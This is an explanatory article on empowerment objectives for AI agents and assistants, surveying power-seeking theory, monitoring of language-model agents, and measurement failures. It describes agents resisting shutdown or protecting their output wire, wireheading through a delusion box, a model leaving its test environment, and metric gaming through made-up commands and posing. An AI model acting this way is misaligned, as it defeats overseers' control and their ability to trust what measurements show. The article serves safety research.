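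Philosophers disagree about how much follows from such theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that they do not establish a claim strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that it has limited predictive use, because in many situations no option clearly gives an agent the most power. According to the paper, it should predict behaviour better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

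These doubts matter much less when power is the objective itself. If power is only a means, designers can in principle choose one of the exceptional reward functions, such as one that makes shutdown the best outcome. They can't do this when the agent maximises its own empowerment, because shutdown always scores zero.

An agent that seeks power as a means to a goal also has a reason to stop. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action keeps three final states available, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3 if the rewards are random. An agent with a goal often does better by giving up an option to pursue that goal. An agent that maximises its own empowerment has no further goal, so it lacks this reason to stop. In one of Ji and colleagues' experiments, the empowerment-maximising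 policy moved a robot gripper behind some blocks and left it there. The gripper knocked the blocks about only after training switched to the separate skill policy.

### From curiosity to power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal learner that maximises reward also seeks power, even without an empowerment objective. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, which considers every computable environment, weights each one by how well it fits past experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A later variant, Self-AIXI, also maximises reward but learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans.

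Their argument rests on a quantity called variational empowerment. For a single step, it is

V = I − D(π* ‖ ζ)

where I is the mutual information between the agent's action and what follows, π* is the optimal policy, and ζ is the agent's current policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ζ is from π* and is zero when they match. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and D falls to zero, so V reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment, and that it will seek power even where this brings no immediate reward.

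The paper assumes that the agent gives the true environment a non-zero probability from the start, has unlimited computation and memory, and can approximate empowerment in practice. It reports no experiments.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. When D falls to zero, V rises to equal I, but I need not rise. For example, an agent might be locked in a cupboard and rewarded for keeping still. Its actions have no effect there, so I is zero. If the agent keeps still half the time at first, D is 1 bit and V is −1. Once it always keeps still, D and V are both zero. Variational empowerment has risen by 1 bit, although the agent's actions still have no effect.

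Hayashi and Takahashi also treat empowerment as a form of curiosity, the drive to reduce uncertainty about the environment, but the two can favour different things. Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching a source of noise that it can't control. Conversely, an agent that understands a door completely can learn nothing more from it, but can still choose whether to open or shut it.

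Curiosity can lead an agent to seek power indirectly. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with Atari games in which staying alive helped an agent satisfy its curiosity. Power is again a means to another goal here, and whether the agent seeks it depends on the environment.

### Penalising empowerment

If rewarding empowerment is dangerous, designers could subtract it from the task reward instead. Amodei and colleagues considered this as a way to keep a robot out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, designers might prefer that a cleaning robot never carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

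They also explained why the simple version fails. A robot beside a vase can break it or leave it alone, which gives the robot 1 bit of control. Once the vase is broken, that choice is gone and the penalty is lower at every later step, so the robot has a reason to break it.

The penalty is also a poor measure of harm. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or not. But if someone nearby writes down everything the robot does, the robot's empowerment is at its maximum, even if the notes affect nobody.

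A blanket penalty on empowerment also discourages useful work, since a cleaning robot needs to open doors and pick up tools. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step for cleaning in the middle of a room, where its empowerment is 2.58 bits. If the penalty exceeds 0.39 points per bit, the robot loses points at every step and would score higher by switching off. A much smaller penalty lets it work but may not outweigh the advantage of carrying the bucket into the wrong room.

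Turner's thesis develops an alternative called attainable utility preservation. The agent is rewarded for its task and penalised whenever it changes its ability to do a set of other tasks. The penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains, so breaking the vase can incur a penalty instead of avoiding one. The method reduced side effects in small grids and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, even when Turner chose the other tasks at random. Turner does not claim that it reliably prevents power-seeking.

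### Measuring empowerment without maximising it

Empowerment can also be used as a measurement. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate the effective empowerment of language models that act through text. Their estimator measures how much better the current text and the chosen action together predict later text than the current text alone does. In two puzzle environments where they could also compute empowerment directly, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

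They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks on copies of real sites. In three of the four task areas, models with higher empowerment also tended to earn more task reward. In a separate case study, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. One version of GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate can.) Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in this estimate to detect when an agent gains more access than intended, without listing every dangerous action beforehand.

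The empowerment measure doesn't capture influence over what other agents believe or decide, so an agent that gained power by persuading people might go unnoticed. Unwanted behaviour can also raise the score. Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment on the Reddit tasks despite performing poorly, because in about 40% of runs it left the test environment for outside websites. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

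A researcher can read the logs and discount these scores, but training on them would reward the agent for producing more error messages. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage metric gaming and unsafe exploration, although in their appendix they also call training on their measure a promising direction for future work.

### Choosing whom to empower

A designer can make an agent maximise another agent's empowerment by changing only whose empowerment appears in the formula, much as Cannell claimed for selfish and altruistic AGIs. Shah and colleagues did this with the pendulums. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent reached the upright position with far less torque of its own.

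A helper of this kind may still seek power, since more resources would let it do more for a person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calls it debatable whether this is a problem if human empowerment rises along with the robot's power. The answer depends partly on whose empowerment rises. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, a flock of 100 agents maximised the control of one designated leader. The leader gained control over its direction, while the others aligned with one another and gave up their own freedom to turn.

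Shah and colleagues chose the leader themselves and did not test what happens when a system identifies the wrong one. But their formula works the same way for any agent named as leader. If the robot in the two-room building mistakes a visitor for the resident, it will open the door for the visitor, raising the visitor's seven-step empowerment by 1 bit, even if the resident wants the door shut. If the visitor needs the robot to open doors, the robot also has a reason to stop the resident from switching it off. The visitor's empowerment does rise, so the score does not show that the robot is helping the wrong person.

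## Why more bits of control can mean fewer goals attained

An assistant can serve the right person, compute that person's empowerment exactly, and still leave them unable to do anything they want. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes someone can bring about and how reliably, but not on how much those outcomes matter. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the two simplest examples. An agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts power to a million homes has at most one bit of empowerment, while an agent whose actions are all written down by someone nearby has maximum empowerment even if it has little impact. Amodei and colleagues explain that empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control more than its total impact.

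They raised both cases as objections to penalising empowerment, but the cases are equally a problem for an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment. The assistant gets 1 bit for giving the person a working heating switch, and 3 bits for hiring a clerk who notes which of eight words the person last spoke. Notes can also hide a fault. Suppose a clerk writes down which button the person pressed on the unreliable lamp. If the notes count as part of the state, the capacity rises from 0.53 bits to 1 bit, even though the lamp fails as often as before.

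### From attained goals to bits of control

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how far control and success can come apart. In their model, a person has one of N possible goals and pursues it for T steps. The robot does not know which goal it is. They relate four quantities:

- Goal attainment is the probability that the person would reach a goal if they pursued it, averaged here over the N goals.
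- Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens.
- Realised influence is the information that passes from the person's actions to the states under the person's actual behaviour. It is a close relative of effective empowerment.
- Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could pass to the states.

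Their main theorem puts these in order:

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

Empowerment is an upper limit on both realised influence and effective empowerment. Realised influence is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. Imagine an observer who guesses the person's goal from whichever goal the person ends up attaining. If no sequence of states satisfies two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain such a good guesser can be. If all goals are equally likely and the average success rate is c, the floor in the simplest version is

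B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) × log₂(N − 1)

where h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. With four goals, certain success gives a floor of 2 bits, a 70% success rate gives 0.64 bits, and a 25% success rate, which random guessing would match, gives zero. Below that rate the floor stays at zero.

Low empowerment therefore limits how often a person can achieve their goals. If a person with four such goals has only half a bit of empowerment, their success rate cannot average more than about 65%. High empowerment does not guarantee success, however, because the inequalities set no minimum on the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with two constructed examples.

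### The switchboard

In the first example, a person stands in a hall with four rooms off it and wants to enter one of them. The hall also has a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and block the doors.

If the switches work, at each step the person can flip one of the seven switches or leave the board alone, which makes eight distinguishable actions. Trying a blocked door doesn't add a ninth because it has the same result as waiting. Three steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment.

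If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, and then stays there. That gives 12 possible histories. Waiting in the hall throughout is the 13th, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Different histories | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of entering the chosen room | 0% | 100% |

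A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches, by a margin of 5.30 bits, and the person can't enter any room.

The margin has no upper limit. With m switches, N rooms and T steps, it is

T × log₂(m + 1) − log₂(NT + 1)

Each extra step multiplies the number of switch histories by eight but adds only four door histories. The switches' margin is 24.6 bits at ten steps and 291 bits at a hundred. Adding switches also widens the margin. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that having at least one more switch than rooms is enough for the board to offer more histories than the doors at any horizon. At three steps, two switches are enough, with 27 histories against 13.

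Part of this growth comes from counting the whole history, whereas the original 2005 definition counts only the final outcome. After three steps, the seven switches can be in 64 arrangements, or 6 bits, while the person with working doors can be in five places, or 2.32 bits. The board still scores higher, but a longer horizon can't raise its score above 7 bits, because seven switches have only 128 arrangements. Adding switches would still raise the score without limit.

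The example depends on the robot having to choose between working doors and working switches. If it could keep both working, it would, because the person would then have 804 possible histories, or 9.65 bits (assuming that nothing can change after the person enters a room). But the four doors add only 0.65 bits to the board. Nine switches with no working doors score 9.97 bits, so the robot would give up access to all four rooms to gain two more switches. Real assistants face similar choices whenever options compete for time, money or space on a screen.

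Ruiz-Serra and colleagues expect the mismatch to be common because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the world. Someone may care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies. A person with four possible goals can use at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control to pursue them, and any further empowerment is surplus. An assistant that maximises empowerment can increase its objective most by adding to this surplus.

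Effective empowerment does better here, at least at first. A person who keeps trying a blocked door has no influence, so realised influence is zero with the switches and 2 bits with the doors. An assistant scored on realised influence would therefore unblock the doors. But if the person gives up and starts flipping switches at random, realised influence can reach 9 bits, and the assistant would keep the doors blocked. Random behaviour scores well because unpredictable actions raise the score, and a person pursuing a known goal acts predictably. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities".

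### The swapped buttons

The other example involves two goals and an unreliable interface, such as a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee. Nine times in ten the machine delivers the drink on the label, and otherwise it delivers nothing. The person is equally likely to want either drink. An observer learns which drink the person wanted, which is 1 bit, if one comes out, and learns nothing otherwise. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits.

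Swapping the wiring makes the tea button deliver coffee and the coffee button deliver tea. If the person presses the same buttons as before, an observer who knows about the swap still learns the person's goal nine times in ten, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits, because swapping two inputs does not change a channel's capacity. But the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

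The same thing happens with any number of goals if the interface always delivers a wrong one in a fixed one-to-one pattern. A calculation based only on how much is revealed about the goal therefore cannot guarantee any level of success.

With two buttons and fixed wiring, the person would probably soon notice the swap and press the other button, and their success rate would recover. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' proof leaves out this adaptation because it holds the person's behaviour fixed. But neither score gives the assistant a reason to wire the machine correctly, and learning a new layout is much harder on a keyboard than on two buttons.

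Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) encountered the keyboard version in *First Contact*, a study of interfaces that learn to interpret a user's commands without knowing the user's task. They pointed out that scrambling the keys of a keyboard preserves the information that passes from key presses to typed characters, since each key still produces one character. Their remedy was to add a second term:

score = I(x; s′ | s) + I(s; x) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

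Here x is the user's command, s is the current state, and s′ is the next state. The first term measures the user's influence on the next state. The second measures how closely commands depend on the current state. Reddy and colleagues assumed that a confusing interface makes people's commands more erratic, which lowers the second term. They also needed the score to reward variety, because an interface that frustrated people into repeating one command would make their commands perfectly predictable.

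In recordings of people typing by eye gaze, controlling a simulated robot arm and playing the game Lunar Lander, the score predicted how well people did in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In a later experiment, 12 people steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by a hidden angle, and an algorithm adjusted the angle to raise the score. In less than 30 minutes, the algorithm found settings that let people reach their targets much faster than random rotations did.

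The algorithm tended to settle on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees. At 180 degrees the cursor moves in the opposite direction to the mouse, much like the swapped buttons. People coped because the reversal is easy to learn, and one participant described "just doing the opposite of what I normally did". The extra term removed the confusing angles but did not reliably distinguish a normal mouse from a reversed one.

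The remedy works only if confusion makes people act erratically. Someone who confidently presses the tea button every time they want tea gives informative commands, even if coffee comes out. A measure of goal attainment falls to zero in this case without any assumption about how people behave when confused, but it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person pursues them.

In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, better performance unexpectedly went with a much lower score. The players had an assistant that prevented crashes by ignoring many of their commands. This reduced their influence on the next moment but increased their influence on the rest of the flight, because they were still flying. When Reddy and colleagues measured influence on the final state of each game, up to 1,000 steps later, the score's correlation with performance became positive. But they discovered the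 problem by comparing the score with the players' results, and an assistant with no task reward would not have those results. They consider the need to know the user's timescale the main limit on the method's generality.

### How often the scores disagree

Constructed examples can't show how common these failures are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each of the 50,000 states, the person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person chose the action most likely to achieve their goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

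The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated scores would share a top state only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

Empowerment agreed less with actual success than with goal revelation. It put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order as goal revelation did, and about 79% in the same order as the floor did. In these simulations, ranking states by the floor is the same as ranking them by the person's average success rate, so an assistant that used empowerment to choose between two randomly selected states would leave the person with the lower success rate about one time in five.

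The setting also favours agreement between empowerment and goal revelation. Every outcome is something the person might want, so there are no useless switches, and the person knows what each action is likely to do, so there are no swapped buttons. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that adding either can reduce the agreement to zero. Even without them, the rank correlation between the two measures fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

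Goal revelation can also be low when the person is doing as well as possible. In a third of the states, two goals had the same best action, so the person would act the same way for either goal and an observer could not tell which one they had.

### Agents that learn to pose

Training experiments provide separate evidence that information can rise without useful control. In skill discovery, an agent learns a set of behaviours without a task reward. Its policy takes a label, such as a number from 1 to 8, as an extra input, and the agent earns reward when a second network can identify the label from the states the agent visits. This reward raises the mutual information between the label and the states, a quantity similar to effective empowerment with labels in place of actions. Swapping the labels does no harm here because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the agent assigns them itself.

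With eight equally likely labels, the maximum is 3 bits. A robot can earn all 3 bits by walking to eight different places, but also by staying where it is and holding one leg at eight slightly different angles. *SCALAR* (2026) notes that the objective can stop improving once the network separates the skills perfectly, which often leaves behaviours that differ only subtly.

In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant with DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a widely used method. Ant learned to hold different postures on the spot instead of walking. For Ant and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, DIAYN and a related method, DADS, produced less change between the start and end of a run than random actions did.

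Park and colleagues used skills learned with DIAYN and DADS to make HalfCheetah jump hurdles, and performance fell as skill training continued from 500,000 to 2 million episodes. They attribute this mainly to the objective's bias towards predictable, static behaviour. The decline fits Goodhart's law, since optimising the proxy further made the skills less useful for the task.

The usual fix had been to give the second network only the robot's position, so that it could tell skills apart only if the robot went to different places. This works because the designers have specified that position matters. Park and colleagues instead proposed LSD, which rewards skills for producing large changes in the state. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) developed the idea further in *METRA*. They argued that mutual information depends on whether an observer can distinguish two behaviours, regardless of how different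 they are. Their method measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. In a comparison with 11 earlier methods, it was the only one that learned to move a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid around using camera images alone.

Researchers disagree about whether this means abandoning mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's success largely fits within the older framework. They show that the way METRA learns to represent states approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information. A simpler method they built on that basis performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. But by their analysis, METRA trains the agent's behaviour on mutual information plus a term that encourages exploration, and their experiments showed that this term matters. Mutual information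 can be part of a successful objective, but the best methods from both sides add something to it.

The addition often comes from people. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) examines what makes the skills found by five skill-discovery methods useful. The sources include recordings of human movement, explicit task rewards and, in the paper's own method, competitive games. Mutual information organises the resulting behaviours into a set of skills that a person can select. Distance is also a proxy, because rewarding a robot for covering ground gives it no information about where its owner wants it to go.

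Designers can also specify which parts of the world the agent should control. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes an earlier method, DUSDi, that rewards information about chosen variables and penalises information about the others. This penalty would discourage playing with useless switches, but it can miss damage. If every skill breaks the same vase, the broken vase doesn't show which skill the agent used, so the penalty is zero.

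### A limit on what the skills can cover

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that even a perfectly trained set of skills will usually leave out the best behaviour for some tasks. Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat each policy as a point. Its coordinates here are the discounted shares of time the policy spends in each state. Maximising mutual information selects policies as far as possible from the average of the selected set, all at the same distance from it.

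This limits the number of different skills. With n states, the average has n − 1 free coordinates, because the shares must add up to 1. The common distance is one more unknown. Each new skill adds an equation that these n unknowns must satisfy, so, except in special cases, there can be at most n different skills, and any extra ones will be duplicates.

The number of policies that are optimal for some reward function can be far larger than the number of skills, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For a person walking around the two-room building with the door open, there are 18 states and five actions, which allows at most 18 skills but up to 5¹⁸, or about 3.8 trillion, of these policies. Each learned skill is optimal for at least one reward function, but in general the set does not include an optimal policy for every reward function.

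Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average behaviour of the learned skills is the best starting point for adapting to a reward function that an adversary has chosen to be as difficult as possible. They assume an idealised kind of learning in which the agent can directly adjust how often it visits each state. The result supports using mutual information to prepare an agent for a later task, though someone must still specify that task.

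### What better computation would fix

Some of these failures come from approximations. An agent with only eight skills can earn the maximum score by posing, but exact empowerment covers everything an agent could do, so a robot that can walk and pose would score higher than one that can only pose. More computing power allows longer horizons, which can reveal the benefit of an assistant that prevents crashes. Better training can also reduce errors in learned estimators.

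The calculations for the switchboard and the swapped buttons, including the 9 bits and the 3.70 bits, are exact, so a robot with unlimited computing power would still block the doors. A longer horizon makes the error larger, and better sensors can too. A robot that can detect each particle of dust can let the person control more things, whether or not the person cares about them. The only way to correct these errors is to tell the assistant something about which outcomes people might want.

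Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself. They suggest using one result to monitor systems already in use. It needs the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, P, and the average number of goals each interaction satisfies, intended or not, K. If all N goals are equally likely, goal revelation is at least

P × log₂(P ÷ (K/N)) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N))

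With four goals, one of them satisfied in each interaction, and a 90% success rate, the formula gives 1.37 bits. But if the system always satisfies one of the three goals the person was not pursuing, the success rate is zero and the formula still gives 0.42 bits. Anyone using the monitor therefore also has to check the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against using the result as a training reward, because that corrupts the measurement.

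## Exploiting the sensors, models and estimators that measure empowerment

The robot that blocked the doors and kept the switches working had calculated the person's empowerment exactly, but a real robot can only estimate it. The estimate depends on the robot's sensors, a model that turns their readings into states, the designers' choice of what counts as an action, and usually a trained network that estimates empowerment in bits. The robot still relies on these parts when designers drop the task reward. Training favours any behaviour that raises the estimate, even by exploiting an error in one of the parts.

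### Mirrors, echoes and the delusion box

Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. An agent can raise that score without gaining any power over the world, for instance by using a mirror or an echo command, which prints back whatever the agent types. Both examples come from Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*.

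If a robot's arm has 64 distinguishable poses but its camera cannot see the arm, the arm adds nothing to the robot's empowerment, because no pose changes the picture. In front of a mirror, the same arm adds up to 6 bits. The echo command adds far more. Each character echoed from a 32-character keyboard carries 5 bits, so a 100-character line carries 500 bits. By comparison, being able to walk to any cell of the two-room building gives 4.17 bits of empowerment.

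Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the general problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program d for the box, and then observes

o = d(oᵉ)

where oᵉ is what the world would have shown it. Ring and Orseau asked what four ideal agents would do with the box. All four are variations on AIXI and differ mainly in what they maximise.

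| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined by observations | Produces the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its environment | Does not use the box consistently |

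The reinforcement learner may use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, out of a maximum of 1, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds confident that it exists. It overwrites only the reward and can still see the world, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations and can no longer see it. The knowledge-seeker behaves as intended because it learns nothing about the world from observations that it programmed the box to produce. Ring and Orseau support these conclusions with informal arguments about idealised agents and report no experiments.

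They did not consider an empowerment maximiser, so the following is an inference from the definition. If capacity is measured from actions to observations, an agent with a delusion box can choose its next observation freely. A black-and-white camera with 20 × 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, so the agent's capacity would be 400 bits, and nothing in the world could give it more through that camera. An agent trained on effective empowerment would fill its camera with random pictures of its own choosing.

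An agent that maximises potential empowerment would not have to switch the box on. In Ring and Orseau's setting the box is always available, so every situation scores 400 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another unless something threatens its access to the box. In the second half of their paper, the environment can do this by rewriting the agent's program. They argue that a reinforcement learner with a delusion box can then behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. An empowerment maximiser with a box would have the same reason to protect itself.

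### Screens the agent can control

The noise that traps curious agents, often called the noisy TV problem, doesn't attract an empowerment maximiser. In the middle of a room, the robot's one-step empowerment is 2.58 bits whether or not it faces a screen of static. (Some cheap estimates lose this protection: AvE, a method for training assistants, scores the variance of final states, which noise also increases.)

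If a remote control also lets the robot select any of 500 channels, the robot has 505 possible outcomes instead of 6, and its empowerment rises to 8.98 bits.

Belikov compares this attraction to the way computer games can hook players by offering many outcomes they can control. A robot that can write in a notebook may similarly learn to fill it with random symbols, because each symbol from an alphabet of K adds log₂ K bits. Two agents can also both earn the maximum without communicating anything useful if they take turns sending random messages and each reply reveals which message came before it.

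Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve this and proposes changing the environment so that every action uses energy and the agent's controls become unreliable when its energy runs low. Its empowerment would then fall, so it would have to leave the toy and recharge. This would interrupt the fixation, but nothing in the score would stop the agent from returning to the toy after recharging. Belikov offers the idea as an experiment and has no results yet.

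### From observations to states

Cannell deals with the mirror by measuring capacity from the agent's actions to the later state of the world instead of to its observations. The arm's pose is part of the state whether or not the camera can see it, so the arm adds the same amount of empowerment everywhere and the mirror adds none. The delusion box also stops adding empowerment, provided that the state excludes the box and the picture it produces. But the channel on a television and the text on a terminal after an echo command are part of the world's state, so control over them still counts as empowerment.

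The robot also has no direct access to the state and must infer it from observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a similar change for utility functions in general, defining them on the agent's model of its environment. It adds that the model must then be accurate, and that a bad model causes simpler failures than self-delusion, such as a person shooting himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

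Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to turn images into a description of the state. They saw this as an advantage because the agent takes account of every object in view and nobody has to choose a representation by hand. But they trained this network together with the empowerment estimator, on a single objective. The network can therefore learn to keep the details that best reveal the agent's actions and discard the rest, even if people care about them, although it can't create information about those actions that was missing from the image.

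The choice of variables matters even in a tiny maze. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, placed a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can visit a cue that shows where the cheese is, or go left or right, which is final. At first each side is equally likely to hold the cheese or the shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable choices and 1 bit of empowerment. Visiting the cue raises this to three choices and 1.58 bits, so empowerment rewards finding out where the cheese is.

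In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position. Left and right then look different from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum and visiting the cue can't increase it. Wilson and colleagues suggest computing empowerment only over observations that matter to the agent's preferences, here the cheese and the shock. This works in the maze, but it makes the objective depend on preferences, which it was meant to avoid.

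Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, use a form of empowerment to choose which concepts an agent represents. They score a concept by how much it expands the agent's future capacity to model and plan, which redefines empowerment as control over internal representations. In their simulations, this form of empowerment contributed more than exploration did to recovering an environment's structure and reusing it in other tasks. A concept that helps the agent plan may still leave out something a person would want it to notice.

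When quantities are continuous, more precise sensors can also raise the empowerment score. Suppose a robot moves a lever by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and reads its position with a typical error of 1 millimetre. If both are normally distributed, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + 10²) = 3.33 bits. With an error of a thousandth of a millimetre, it is 13.29 bits, although the lever moves no further. As the error approaches zero, the information grows without limit. Belikov notes that a policy can also raise the score by making larger movements, and recommends limiting their range and adding noise. The amount of noise the designers choose then determines how small a difference counts.

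*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that, with continuous states, an agent can have unlimited empowerment and yet gain almost nothing by adapting to a continuous reward function. For example, a robot that can move only a tiny distance, but with perfect precision, has infinitely many outcomes to choose from, yet a reward that varies smoothly is nearly the same for all of them. With finitely many states, a state's empowerment does set a minimum on how much an agent can gain there by adapting to an unknown reward function, but only if the reward function is equally likely to favour any direction.

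### Actions nobody could find

Capacity is a maximum over every way of choosing action sequences, including sequences that no real agent would ever find. Cannell's example is other people's cryptocurrency. Some fairly short string of characters would give anyone who typed it control of billions of dollars, so a naive calculation counts that money as already the agent's.

A keypad illustrates the error. Suppose one of 10,000 codes opens a door, and a person has one attempt. There are two possible outcomes, so empowerment is 1 bit whether or not the person knows the code. This figure assumes that the person enters the right code half the time. If the person guesses at random, the mutual information is about 0.0015 bits.

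Wilson and colleagues distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the real probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. Subjective empowerment gives a sensible answer for the keypad. A person who doesn't know the code thinks every code is equally unlikely to work, so choosing between codes gives them 0 bits of subjective empowerment. Once they learn the code, the choice gives them 1 bit.

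The cryptocurrency is a harder case because an owner's public key, once on record, mathematically determines the private key that unlocks the money. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the private key, but a real agent would run out of time. To assess its own power correctly, an agent must therefore model how much it can compute as well as what it knows.

The agent also needs a model of its own hardware. The original formula treats the agent as a black box outside the world that can always send out any action. But someone can take a real agent apart or unplug the wire that carries its output. If the agent identifies its actions with the contents of a memory location, it may keep predicting that they will have effects after the wire is unplugged. Cannell concludes that the agent must learn to represent its actions as physical influence. This makes the estimate more accurate,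 but it also gives an agent that maximises its own empowerment a reason to protect the wire.

Assistants can make the same mistake about people. If someone who can't fly sits at the controls of a helicopter, a calculation based on what their hands could do gives a very high score, because small movements of the controls send the helicopter to different places. A taxi scores far fewer bits, though it is much more useful to them. Effective empowerment doesn't count skills people lack, but it also leaves out options they have but choose not to use. Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", what an agent can actually do, but they have no operational definition of it.

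Cannell expects powerful AI systems to overcome these problems because they will need realistic models of themselves for any purpose. They may well need such models, but a system can accurately model its own limits, or a person's, and still maximise a formula that ignores those limits.

### A lower bound from a learned decoder

Exact capacity is out of reach in large environments, so Mohamed and Rezende maximise a lower bound on it. The derivation has three steps. The first is to write mutual information as a reduction in uncertainty about the actions:

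I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

Here s is the current state, A is the sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows it. The agent can calculate the first term because it sets the probabilities of its own actions. The second term depends on p(a | s, s′), the true probability of each sequence given the outcome, which the agent doesn't know.

The next step is to train a network q, the decoder, to guess the actions from the two states. On average, the real actions are at least as surprising to the decoder as they would be to an observer who knew the true probabilities, so

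H(A | S′, s) ≤ −E[ log₂ q(A | s, S′) ]

where E is the average over actions and their outcomes. Substituting this into the first equation gives the bound:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[ log₂ q(A | s, S′) ]

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, which is zero if the decoder is perfect. Mohamed and Rezende estimate empowerment by adjusting the decoder and the action probabilities to maximise the right-hand side.

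Suppose the person in the middle of a room picks one of the five actions at random. A perfect decoder gives the full 2.32 bits. A decoder that always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct action gives 2.32 + log₂ 0.8 = 2 bits, and one that assigns equal probability to all five actions gives zero.

Mohamed and Rezende checked their method against exact calculations of empowerment in environments with at most 400 states, few enough for the agent to visit them all. Their estimates were highest in the same places as the exact values, and in a two-room environment the two had a correlation of 1.00.

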